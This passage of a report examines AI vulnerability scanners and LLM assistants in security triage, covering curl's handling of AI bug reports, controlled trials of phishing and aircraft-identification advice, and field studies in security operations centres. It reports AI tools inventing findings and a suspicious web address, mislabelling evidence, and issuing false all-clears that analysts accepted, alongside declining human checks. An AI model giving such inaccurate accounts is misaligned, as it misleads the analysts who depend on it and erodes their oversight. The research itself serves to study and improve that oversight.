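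This reflects the project's criteria as well as the tool's judgement, because the project had recently become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg says he wants to decline more findings that don't hurt any users or existing applications, because every confirmed vulnerability requires an advisory and an entry in the public CVE catalogue, and organisations around the world then have to respond to it.

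Many of the borderline cases involve combinations of options that a model devised and that real programs are unlikely to use. Others cause a failure every time, so a developer who used that combination would notice at once. Calling these "just bugs" is reasonable, but another project could decide to treat them as security matters. The CVE system's appeals process limits this freedom somewhat, because another body can catalogue a real vulnerability if curl refuses to.

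Maintainers also change their minds about whether a finding is a vulnerability. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrew the confirmation the same day and called it a bug. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is the best available standard for judging tools, but it comes from people who have limited time and disagree about borderline cases. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, which lets outsiders dispute its ratings.

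Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, used the same scanner to discover that curl could keep using a block of memory after releasing it. A malicious server could exploit this during an upload, most likely causing a crash but in principle running its own code on the user's computer. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity, a level they had assigned only twice since 2021, and brought forward the next release to fix it. They didn't rate it critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions, including an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory.

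A maintainer who had learned from the 45 findings to ignore the scanner would have wrongly dismissed this one. A named researcher reported the serious flaw to curl individually, with a complete environment for reproducing it, while the 45 findings arrived together in an automated email. Some of the difference between the two cases may therefore come from the care taken in selecting and preparing the report, but one serious finding isn't enough to show how much.

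### Duplicates and proof

Better tools lead many people to find the same flaw, a problem that precision doesn't measure. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were using the same tools to find the same things. He asked reporters to add to the AI's work by reading the documentation and writing a patch. Stenberg also counts duplicate reports as a burden on curl.

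Duplicates make the number of reports a poor measure of the number of flaws. If ten people send the same correct finding, the project has ten accurate reports but only one vulnerability. Ten reports from the same model also add little more confidence than one, because they repeat the same judgement. The second checks in the base-rate section had a similar problem, since they shared the first tool's mistakes.

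They do contain some information about urgency, because if several strangers can find a flaw with tools that anyone can buy, an attacker can too. Developers traditionally keep a vulnerability secret under an embargo until they have a fix. According to Elektroniktidningen's report, Willy Tarreau, who also maintains the network program HAProxy, considers embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same flaw the next day.

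GitHub has responded to its own flood of reports by requiring a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact. It closes reports in categories it has already declared ineligible, which can lower the reporter's reputation score on HackerOne. Reporters therefore risk something when they send a speculative report. The curl bounty never achieved this, and Stenberg complained that its penalties were too weak to deter anyone.

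GitHub requires both a working demonstration and evidence of what an attacker would gain, and these stop different errors. Requiring a demonstration would have stopped the fabricated report in Stenberg's slides, provided that someone ran the demonstration instead of just reading a description of it. It would have done much less about the OSS Scanner findings, which already came with reproducers. Most of those findings were real bugs wrongly described as security problems, an error that only the evidence of attacker gain addresses.

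Stricter rules and slower reviews can also drive away good researchers. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He doesn't expect to keep sending his best research to programmes that can't distinguish him from people without a track record. If enough experienced researchers withhold their best work, the share of good reports will fall even if the tools don't change.

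### What published totals leave out

AI developers and software companies usually publish the number of vulnerabilities they found or fixed. Stenberg's slides give totals for spring 2026, including 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox, 127 in Chrome (up from 30) and at least 52 in Apple's products (up from 20). These totals are evidence that companies are repairing far more flaws than before, but they don't measure false alarms because they exclude findings that engineers examined and rejected.

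The total of 271 Firefox fixes does not show how many findings engineers examined. They would have examined about 300 if 90% of the findings had been real, or about 1,800 if 15% had been real, as with curl's reports. Judging a tool's precision requires the number of findings it produced, the number people checked, and the number they confirmed. A count of fixes also leaves out how often engineers lowered a severity rating.

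Companies have good reasons to publicize their successes, and users benefit when many vulnerabilities are repaired. But a developer that chooses which results to announce will tend to pick a serious flaw over a batch of 45 findings that yielded five minor flaws. If Anthropic's scanner were known only for finding the memory flaw in curl, it would seem far better at telling real flaws from false alarms than it does with both results in view.

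curl's record avoids much of this selection, since an independent team checks the findings and publishes the failures. Its figures still may not apply elsewhere. curl is unusually well tested, so it has fewer easy vulnerabilities to find, and its fame attracts more people who want to find one. A scan of a neglected program could produce many more real vulnerabilities with the same tool. It could also produce more false alarms that nobody notices, because a neglected program may have no one with the time or knowledge to reject them.

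### The cost of triage

Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a company that sells application-security products. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. The company calculated that reviewing the findings at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in security engineers' time, before any fixes.

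The $128,000 is a calculated estimate, not a recorded expense, and corresponds to 1,780 hours at about $72 an hour. The estimate doesn't show how many findings were real, which matters more than the total. Identifying each real problem would cost about $240 if 15% of the findings were real but $40 if 90% were, and many companies would gladly pay $40. The estimate also assumes that a team reviews every finding separately. When thousands of warnings have one cause, as with the coding habit in gpac, a reviewer can dismiss many of them together.

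Thirty minutes may be far too little for a finding that turns out to be real. Stenberg says curl's vulnerability reports take hours to days of work per issue. The maintainers verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out which versions contain the flaw, write an advisory and correspond with the reporter. He finds that the repair itself is usually quick and that better reports take more time. Maintainers can stop work on an invented flaw as soon as someone exposes it, but they have to decide whether a plausible one crosses a security boundary.

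The length of the reports adds to this. AI-written reports now often run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, even when the problem is simple. Stenberg prefers reports that begin with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem. Senders could easily add one, and it would show that they had understood the finding.

More accurate reports can therefore still leave maintainers worse off. In May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). Four days later, Stenberg had assessed most of them. Security reports filled almost all his working days around that time. He was working more than ever, although 50-hour weeks were already typical for him, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

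The maintainers first responded by refusing vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. They used the time for holidays and neglected features. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no resulting attacks but acknowledged that it was too early to be sure. A pause does not improve triage, because it holds back true findings as well as false alarms. It can still be justified if exhausted maintainers would otherwise make worse decisions or leave.

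Reports were still infrequent in mid-August, but by early September the project again had a long queue of issues, most of them from Aisle. As its second response, the project decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg hopes that other people will help to assess findings, write fixes and look for similar flaws nearby, but he doesn't expect each report to take less work.

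Publishing a flaw before a fix is available gives attackers more time to use it, so curl still handles high and critical reports in private. This arrangement depends on reporters not mistaking a serious flaw for a minor one. Stenberg thinks such mistakes are unlikely because researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find. The 45 OSS Scanner findings offer some support for his view, since the maintainers rated none of them higher than the tool had.

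## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

curl's record shows which findings the maintainers accepted, but not what they would have decided if no tool had made a claim. Experiments can show this, because the researchers know the right answers and control what advice each person sees.

### How to measure automation bias

In a typical experiment, some people judge cases alone and others judge the same cases with advice, some of it deliberately wrong. The wrong advice is needed to detect automation bias, because if the advice were always right, people who checked it and people who accepted it unchecked could both agree with it every time.

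The group that works without AI advice is just as important as the group that receives it, because unaided people also make mistakes. Automation bias is the difference between the two groups' error rates. If 30 of 100 reviewers with advice accept a false alarm about `store_name`, and 25 of 100 would have made the same mistake unaided, the advice misled only about five.

Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone overlooks a danger because the software raised no alarm. A tool may cause many errors of one kind and few of the other, so a full test must include both false alarms and threats that the tool misses.

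### Phishing analysts with a fallible assistant

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and security analysts sort the reports, most of which are about harmless messages. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that Microsoft built to sort these reports. Bono works at Microsoft, which ran the trial and sells the agent.

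The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Of these analysts, 52 worked alone and 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. (The other 59 received the emails in an order based on the verdicts, without knowing that AI was involved.)

The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the collection, so Bono added two false verdicts to every queue, a "malicious" verdict on a harmless email and a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious one. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were right.

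| Agent's verdict | Truth | Wrong judgments by analysts working alone | Wrong judgments by analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted false alarm) | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Not malicious | Malicious (planted all-clear) | 17% | 46% |

The false all-clear raised the share of analysts who missed the malicious email from 17% to 46%. This fits the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, in which practitioners worried that over-reliant analysts would miss attacks.

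More than half of the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts accepted the planted false alarm, but nearly half of those working alone also thought the email was malicious. The difference of 6 percentage points was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking, noting that those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails. He may be right, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the result is consistent with anything from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 points more. The trial is therefore good evidence that people trust a false all-clear, but it doesn't establish how much they trust a false alarm.

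The agent's all-clears also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw them wrongly called 14% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 35% for those working alone. In a queue with 19 correct all-clears and one false one, the all-clears would lead to about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks, or 14 false alarms avoided for each additional attack missed. Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and by that weighting the all-clears do more good than harm. They would do more harm than good if a missed attack were 500 times as bad as a false alarm, as Ulvila and Gaffney assumed for intrusions.

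In the product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts never see them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the all-clears. But analysts in the trial caught 54% of the planted false all-clears, all of which automatic closure would have missed. Across all five malicious emails in a queue, analysts who saw the verdicts and read every email caught about 81%. They would have caught 70% if the agent had closed the emails it cleared.

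Reading every email is slow, since 20 of the 25 carried an all-clear. Bono calculates that with an agent as fallible as the one in the trial and automatic closure of all-clear emails, analysts find about three times as many malicious emails per minute as they do alone. A company with too few analysts to read its whole queue could reasonably accept the lower detection rate, but one with enough staff would be giving up a useful check.

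### Trials that measured average performance

Bono also co-authored three trials of Microsoft's other AI tools for security and IT staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave participants four tasks, including summarising an incident and analysing a script, and found large improvements in speed and accuracy. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) report that quality in that earlier trial improved by 35% for novices and 7% for professionals.

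In Bono and Xu's trial, 181 freelance IT administrators investigated failed logins and misconfigured devices. Those with Copilot were 35% more accurate, earning 7.0 of 11 points compared with 5.2 without it, and took 30% less time after adjustment for accuracy. The trial had no planted errors, and the scores don't show how many of the points Copilot users missed were due to accepting its wrong answers.

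The third trial tested an agent that helps administrators set the rules for who may log in to a company's systems. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) report that 162 administrators were 48% more accurate with the agent and 43% faster at equal accuracy. These averages, too, combine the tasks on which the agent helped with any on which it misled administrators.

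Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* uses a trial of 147 security professionals to advertise Copilot for Security, and the company has a commercial interest in the results. The reported gains may well be real, but a tool can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at catching its mistakes, as the phishing agent did. A buyer needs to know about both effects.

### Identifying aircraft

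Two experiments by academic and policy researchers used a military task that resembles triage. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

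People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more strike a better balance.

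However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Following correct advice is sensible, so the curve shows whom the AI influenced but gives much less information about whom it misled.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at wrong advice separately. They repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. They used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Their statistical model predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%.

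The raw rates are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or 1,580. The raw comparison covers 1,592 rounds, which is too many for those with correct advice to have been excluded. The same problem affects a second result, that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, because this figure probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already right.

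Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. One of the three researchers works at the academy. But the cadets also took part three years after the public and were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing loses little by following advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

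Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A vendor's claims about testing could influence a security team in the same way.

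These experiments measured only errors of commission. Participants had to examine every aircraft, so a missing AI alarm could not lead them to overlook one.

### When correcting an error takes effort

Rejecting a tool's output often takes more work than accepting it. A developer might merge a suggested patch with one click but have to write a justification to decline it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a difference in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. The German Research Foundation and two research institutes funded the work.

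Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 is a category of greenhouse gas emissions.) They had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the supposed AI answers and planted errors in them. Half of the participants could simply mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

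People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics.

The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to intervene but no less accurate overall. Whether that is good depends on the relative harm of the two errors, as it did for the threshold in the base-rate section. It would be welcome where reviewers often change sound code, but dangerous where they often overlook real flaws. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

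The models in Jin and Chen's tests rejected more correct programs when they had to supply a fix, while people rejected fewer correct figures when they had to do so. This may be because supplying a fix requires effort from a person but almost none from a model. That is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

The type of error mattered far more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts. In one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggested figure that required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting to confirm. Recognising mistakes about security boundaries, such as most of those that OSS Scanner made about curl, also requires understanding the rules. A reviewer who reliably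 spots an invented function name may still miss them.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. This correlation doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could compare ways of using AI advice but couldn't measure how much bias the advice caused.

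### Frequent errors and rare attacks

Axelsson expected frequent false alarms to teach security officers to ignore true ones. Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this idea. Half of the participants received three wrong suggestions first, and the other half received three correct ones. This difference had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven suggestions.

Three errors may be too few to destroy trust, and people who didn't notice them had no reason to become suspicious. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms from the same tool has much more reason to distrust it. The result is evidence against the idea that a bad first impression is enough to make people ignore a tool, but Axelsson was concerned with the effect of months of experience.

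A very reliable tool creates the opposite risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a tool can therefore reduce its mistakes but raise the share that people miss.

Reducing the AI's false all-clears can still be worthwhile, as the phishing trial shows. If one all-clear in 100 were false instead of one in 20, analysts who behaved as they did in the trial would avoid about 72 false alarms for each additional missed attack, up from 14. They would have to become several times more likely to miss the remaining errors to cancel that gain.

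Rare attacks may make people less careful too. In the trial, a fifth of the emails were malicious, compared with about 12% in the sample from Microsoft's staff. Bono uses the error rates and times he measured to estimate performance when attacks are more or less common, which assumes that analysts search as carefully when attacks are scarce. That assumption may hold between 12% and 20%, but it is much less certain for a team that sees one real attack among thousands of alerts, because an experiment with 25 emails can't reproduce the boredom of that job.

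### Explanations

Many tools explain their verdicts so that people can spot bad reasoning. The phishing agent also explained its verdicts, and Bono attached plausible explanations to the planted errors. For example, for a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, he reused the agent's explanation for a genuine one. Nearly half of the analysts missed the danger, so the explanation clearly didn't protect them. But they saw it together with the verdict, so the trial doesn't show whether the explanation made them more or less likely to miss it.

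*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results in about 40 studies of AI systems that help people interpret data. In some studies, people thought about the system's recommendation for longer when they were shown evidence against it, but in another this only added to their workload. Information about the model as a whole, such as its training data and known weaknesses, reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others.

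Ziadeh and Knoche think much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. People who judge a text or an image can examine the original, so a general account of how the model works adds little. They need such an account more when the model makes a prediction from a large table of numbers. Code is text, although a reviewer may have to search a long way for the relevant part. This suggests that an explanation of a finding about `store_name` would help more if it named the caller and the line where the caller checks the length, so that the reviewer could read that code.

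This also fits a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite. The review concluded that designs reduce automation bias most when they get people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposed remedy is to make people record their own judgment first. Ziadeh and Knoche cite a study in which people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation before forming an opinion. They also cite three studies as evidence that people who form a hypothesis before consulting the AI can use it more appropriately and decide more accurately.

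The aircraft experiments show that answering before seeing the advice does not fully prevent over-reliance. Every participant did this, and the public still followed wrong AI advice in about 18% of the easy cases. The rate might have been higher if they had seen the advice at once, but the experiments did not test this. Participants also had only a few seconds to form their first opinion, which would have made it easier to abandon.

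In security work, the main obstacle to having analysts make their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict is time. Bono attributes about 80% of the phishing agent's productivity gain to analysts not having to read the emails it classified as harmless. Analysts who had to judge every email first would lose most of that gain. The procedure is more practical for a small number of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to disconnect a server, where a mistake would do much more harm than taking ten minutes to think independently. It also can't help with an attack that raises no alert, because nobody is asked to judge it.

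### Students, crowd workers and security staff

Most of these participants were not doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this exaggerates automation bias. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay and had no stake in the result. Two others gave experts a task unrelated to their work. Where experts did a realistic version of their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias, and four found none. (These groups add up to ten studies with bias, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

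People who are responsible for a decision probably check it more carefully, but the tasks in these studies also differed in difficulty. In many of the studies that found bias, participants made predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which are harder to check than statements about the present. Motivation may therefore explain less of the difference in results than it seems to. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only 75 pence.

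The phishing trial is the most relevant test of whether professional experience protects people from bad AI advice. The participants were security analysts doing a normal part of their job, and they earned more for being fast and accurate, but a false all-clear still misled many of them. Experience didn't obviously help, since analysts with less than a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors. Bono suggests that junior analysts sort more phishing reports in their daily work, in which case recent practice may matter more than seniority.

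Even so, these analysts were judging another company's email. They didn't know its suppliers, its newsletters or the habits of its staff, and when they worked alone, most of the emails they called malicious were harmless. Analysts judging their own company's email would know more and would have to deal with the consequences of a missed attack, so they might rely less on the agent than the participants did. But they would also use it every day, and months of correct verdicts could make them trust it more.

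The results apply less directly to code review. A reviewer can often settle a doubtful finding by running the program or reading the calling code, whereas the phishing analysts had to judge from a fixed set of files. That should make errors easier to catch if the reviewer takes the time to look.

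## Interviews and observation in security operations centres

The phishing trial tested analysts on another company's email. Researchers who interview analysts or work beside them can learn how people treat AI advice in their own jobs over months. But nobody in a working SOC has a list of right answers to check the analysts' decisions against.

### Correct alerts about harmless activity

Before SOCs began using language models, much of this research was about false alarms. In the often-cited *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied the views of 21 practitioners from several organisations. The 99% in the title shouldn't be read as a measured rate, because 21 people's accounts can't establish one.

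"False positive" also covers more than software errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 study's observation that most alerts are harmless events that happen to match a detection rule. It reproduces an example from a university, where a campus computer had contacted an address belonging to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The rule had matched correctly, and attackers do use these tunnels, but students also use them to run their own projects.

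Such alerts are hard to eliminate. A rule that ignored every tunnel would also ignore the attackers' tunnels, so somebody has to know what is normal in that organisation. A language model without this knowledge is no better than the rule at telling normal activity from an attack, as with the nightly backups that a model kept flagging.

A 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, which Thurner and colleagues cite as an exception, found that practitioners were more troubled by mismatches within the organisation than by false alarms, such as managers focusing on metrics while analysts cared about whether their tools were usable. False alarms could still be common in these centres, because an analyst may close harmless alerts all day and regard that as the job.

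### Tasks practitioners would hand over

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. Each person listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, and sketched an ideal workflow. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

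| Task | Practitioners' view | Use they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Writing incident reports | Valuable and feasible | One SOC moved from a trial to regular use |
| Summarising news of current threats | Helpful, according to almost all | Common |
| Writing searches of log data | Useful, but general chatbots often get them wrong | Some use tools built into their log software |
| Writing detection rules | Needs detailed knowledge of the customer's systems | One engineer's trial mixed up different products |
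| Triage of alerts | Valuable as assistance, less welcome as automation | One trial gave answers that were too generic; one large company automates some alerts |
| Raising alarms from raw logs | Imaginable to about half, but hard to achieve | None |
| Decoding disguised malicious software | Beyond language models | None |

Practitioners were most willing to hand a language model tasks that produce text for someone to read, and least willing to let it decide what counts as an attack. One red teamer objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms", and a security chief pointed out that a SOC with millions of log entries a day can't feed them all to a language model.

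The interviewees mostly blamed their own SOCs for the models' poor results, citing security products that don't exchange data and a lack of information about customers' systems. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees may be wrong about the causes, because they are experts in security and not in language models. Their views of what models can do may also be out of date, since some interviews took place in early 2025, but a better model would still need information about the customer.

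### Why over-reliance worried them most

Near the end of each interview, the researchers asked how serious each of five risks was. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, ahead of hallucination, in which a model produces inaccurate or invented information. The other three risks were bias, data leaks and a decline in a model's performance over time.

Most participants also considered the impact of hallucinations critical, but about half attributed them to missing context, which a SOC could in principle supply. Participants saw over-reliance as a human problem and were less sure how to solve it. They thought that inexperienced analysts trust suggestions more, that tired or hurried ones use them as a shortcut, and that a coherent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Some also expected analysts to feel less responsible for a decision they shared with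 a machine.

A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager predicted that people would skip a review because the tool had worked well so far, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to let it.

This explains why their worry moved from false alarms to missed attacks. An analyst who checks a false alarm loses some time but discovers the error, while one who accepts a false all-clear may unknowingly leave an attacker in the network. The more alerts a SOC lets a model dismiss, the more its safety depends on the model not making errors that go unnoticed. These practitioners still cared about false alarms, and one gave the example of a model that wrongly isolates a critical server.

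The evidence for this shift is indirect because nobody interviewed the same people before and after they adopted language models. The comparison is between this group and participants in older studies of other tools. The researchers also supplied the term "over-reliance" and defined it as a danger to human oversight, which may have raised its rating. However, participants had voiced concerns freely before they saw the list.

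A majority wanted models to prefer false alarms to missed threats and leave the final check to people. This is the smoke-detector argument from the section on base rates, and it holds only if people do the checking. The same group named time pressure and fatigue as causes of over-reliance, and extra false alarms would increase both. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others considered the tools most useful for junior staff.

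### The pressure to adopt

In earlier studies, doubts about reliability led SOCs to avoid AI tools. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts but intended to adopt the tools anyway. They argued that attackers were already using language models and that defenders had to keep up. Security chiefs added that the number of alerts had made automation essential.

Commercial competition increased the pressure. One engineer predicted that companies that engaged with the technology early would gain a significant advantage, and another said of his company's adoption that there was "no turning back now". Both work for firms that monitor other organisations' systems and can lose customers if their service is slower or more expensive. The study probably overstates how widespread this attitude is, because it recruited only people who had used language models and excluded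 three applicants who hadn't.

Safeguards lagged behind adoption. In almost every interview, someone proposed connecting the model to the organisation's own documents, but only one participant reported doing so, and none had retrained a model on their own data. The safeguard they described as standing practice was human review, which over-reliance weakens.

### What analysts ask language models

Records of how analysts use language models are less worrying than the interviews. *LLMs in the SOC*, by Singh, Tariq and colleagues, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to a language model over ten months. According to Thurner and colleagues, the analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, and 31% of the queries were about what a command meant. They seldom asked the model to make a high-stakes decision.

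Analysts averaged only about seven queries each per month, so they weren't relying on the model for every alert. But the model's explanation can still determine an analyst's decision, even when the analyst asked only for information. If an analyst asks what a command does and the model wrongly describes it as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert because of that answer. The log would record a request for information, but it can't show whether the analyst verified the reply.

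Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, observed more of what happens after an AI tool gives an answer. Two researchers spent six months with a multinational company's SOC, mostly by video call, and built tools with its staff. One tool wrote searches of log data, one drafted explanations of how an incident had happened, and one looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the monitoring system.

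Analysts treated the output as provisional. They asked whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking it took more time than the tool saved. An early version of the search tool filled in generic or invented values, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They used it more after the researchers added a field for the actual log data and examples from the analysts' own investigations.

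One new recruit said that he regularly began investigations by reading the drafted explanation, to work out how to approach the alert and understand its cause. This may be a good way to learn, but it also meant that the least experienced person saw the tool's account before forming his own, which can increase reliance on AI. Hahn and colleagues did not measure how accurate the explanations were or how often analysts missed an error in them.

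### An assistant built inside a working SOC

The most detailed observations come from the university SOC with the Cloudflare alert. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts during a 14-month study and built an assistant called the Companion. It reads an alert, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the computer and its owner, and drafts a report. It can't change any system or close a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert and its outcome). In the last four months of the study, Banstola and colleagues gave it to other experienced analysts, who could use or ignore it.

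The researchers compared 108 of the Companion's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed. Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on only 69%. They often accepted the Companion's account of the evidence but decided for themselves what the evidence meant.

The next table breaks this down by the Companion's verdict. Not every cell appears in the published counts, but the missing values can be calculated exactly from them.

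| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict | Analyst removed the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | Not possible | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | Not possible | 10 |

Banstola and colleagues suggest that the analysts' corrections ease the concern about excessive trust, and the corrections are good evidence that analysts didn't simply accept alarms. But nearly all the corrections made the verdict less serious, and analysts overturned none of the 38 all-clears. The all-clears may all have been right, as most alerts in a SOC are harmless, but the result would be the same if analysts had stopped examining them, which is what the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared. In the phishing trial, too, false all-clears misled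 people more clearly than false alarms did.

Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts changed to harmless, 15 concerned Cloudflare tunnels. The researchers attribute the Companion's uncertainty to its lack of a base rate, since the analysts knew that tunnels were common on a campus full of students. That knowledge makes "harmless" the best guess for each alert, but it doesn't distinguish a student's tunnel from an attacker's. Analysts also deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty from 26 reports, so later readers would not know about it.

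Some of the Companion's errors were clear-cut. In one case it treated a malware sample mentioned in an alert's reference links as if someone had found it on the computer. In another it invented a suspicious web address that looked just like the real ones in the draft. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from. Analysts rarely asked such questions, and they sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

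Making the evidence easier to check seems to have increased use of the Companion. At first it reported its lookups as text, and analysts brought it only three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it consulted, which the text-only model could not have invented. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of later tickets, and by the last four weeks they were using the Companion for nearly half of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot proves what a lookup returned, but not that the Companion looked in the right places or drew the right conclusion.

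The three most frequent users estimated that the Companion saved them between 30% and 50% of their time. One said he no longer worked tickets without it and had more time for analysis. The records don't show how much of the time was saved on lookups and how much, if any, was saved by checking less.

### CyberAlly and growing trust

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer account of declining checks, based on wargames on a simulated port computer network. The wargames tested CyberAlly, an assistant that ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT models the researchers had adapted with data from earlier exercises. Attackers tried to falsify depth readings, stop a conveyor belt and disrupt an automated train, while defenders worked with CyberAlly through a chat channel.

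At first the defenders verified everything the AI suggested. As they came to trust it, they stepped in only when they thought it necessary, and by the final scenario it was handling most routine work alone. The researchers had planned this shift, increasing the AI's authority in steps. Defenders still supervised its responses and sometimes reversed them, for instance when it blocked something by mistake.

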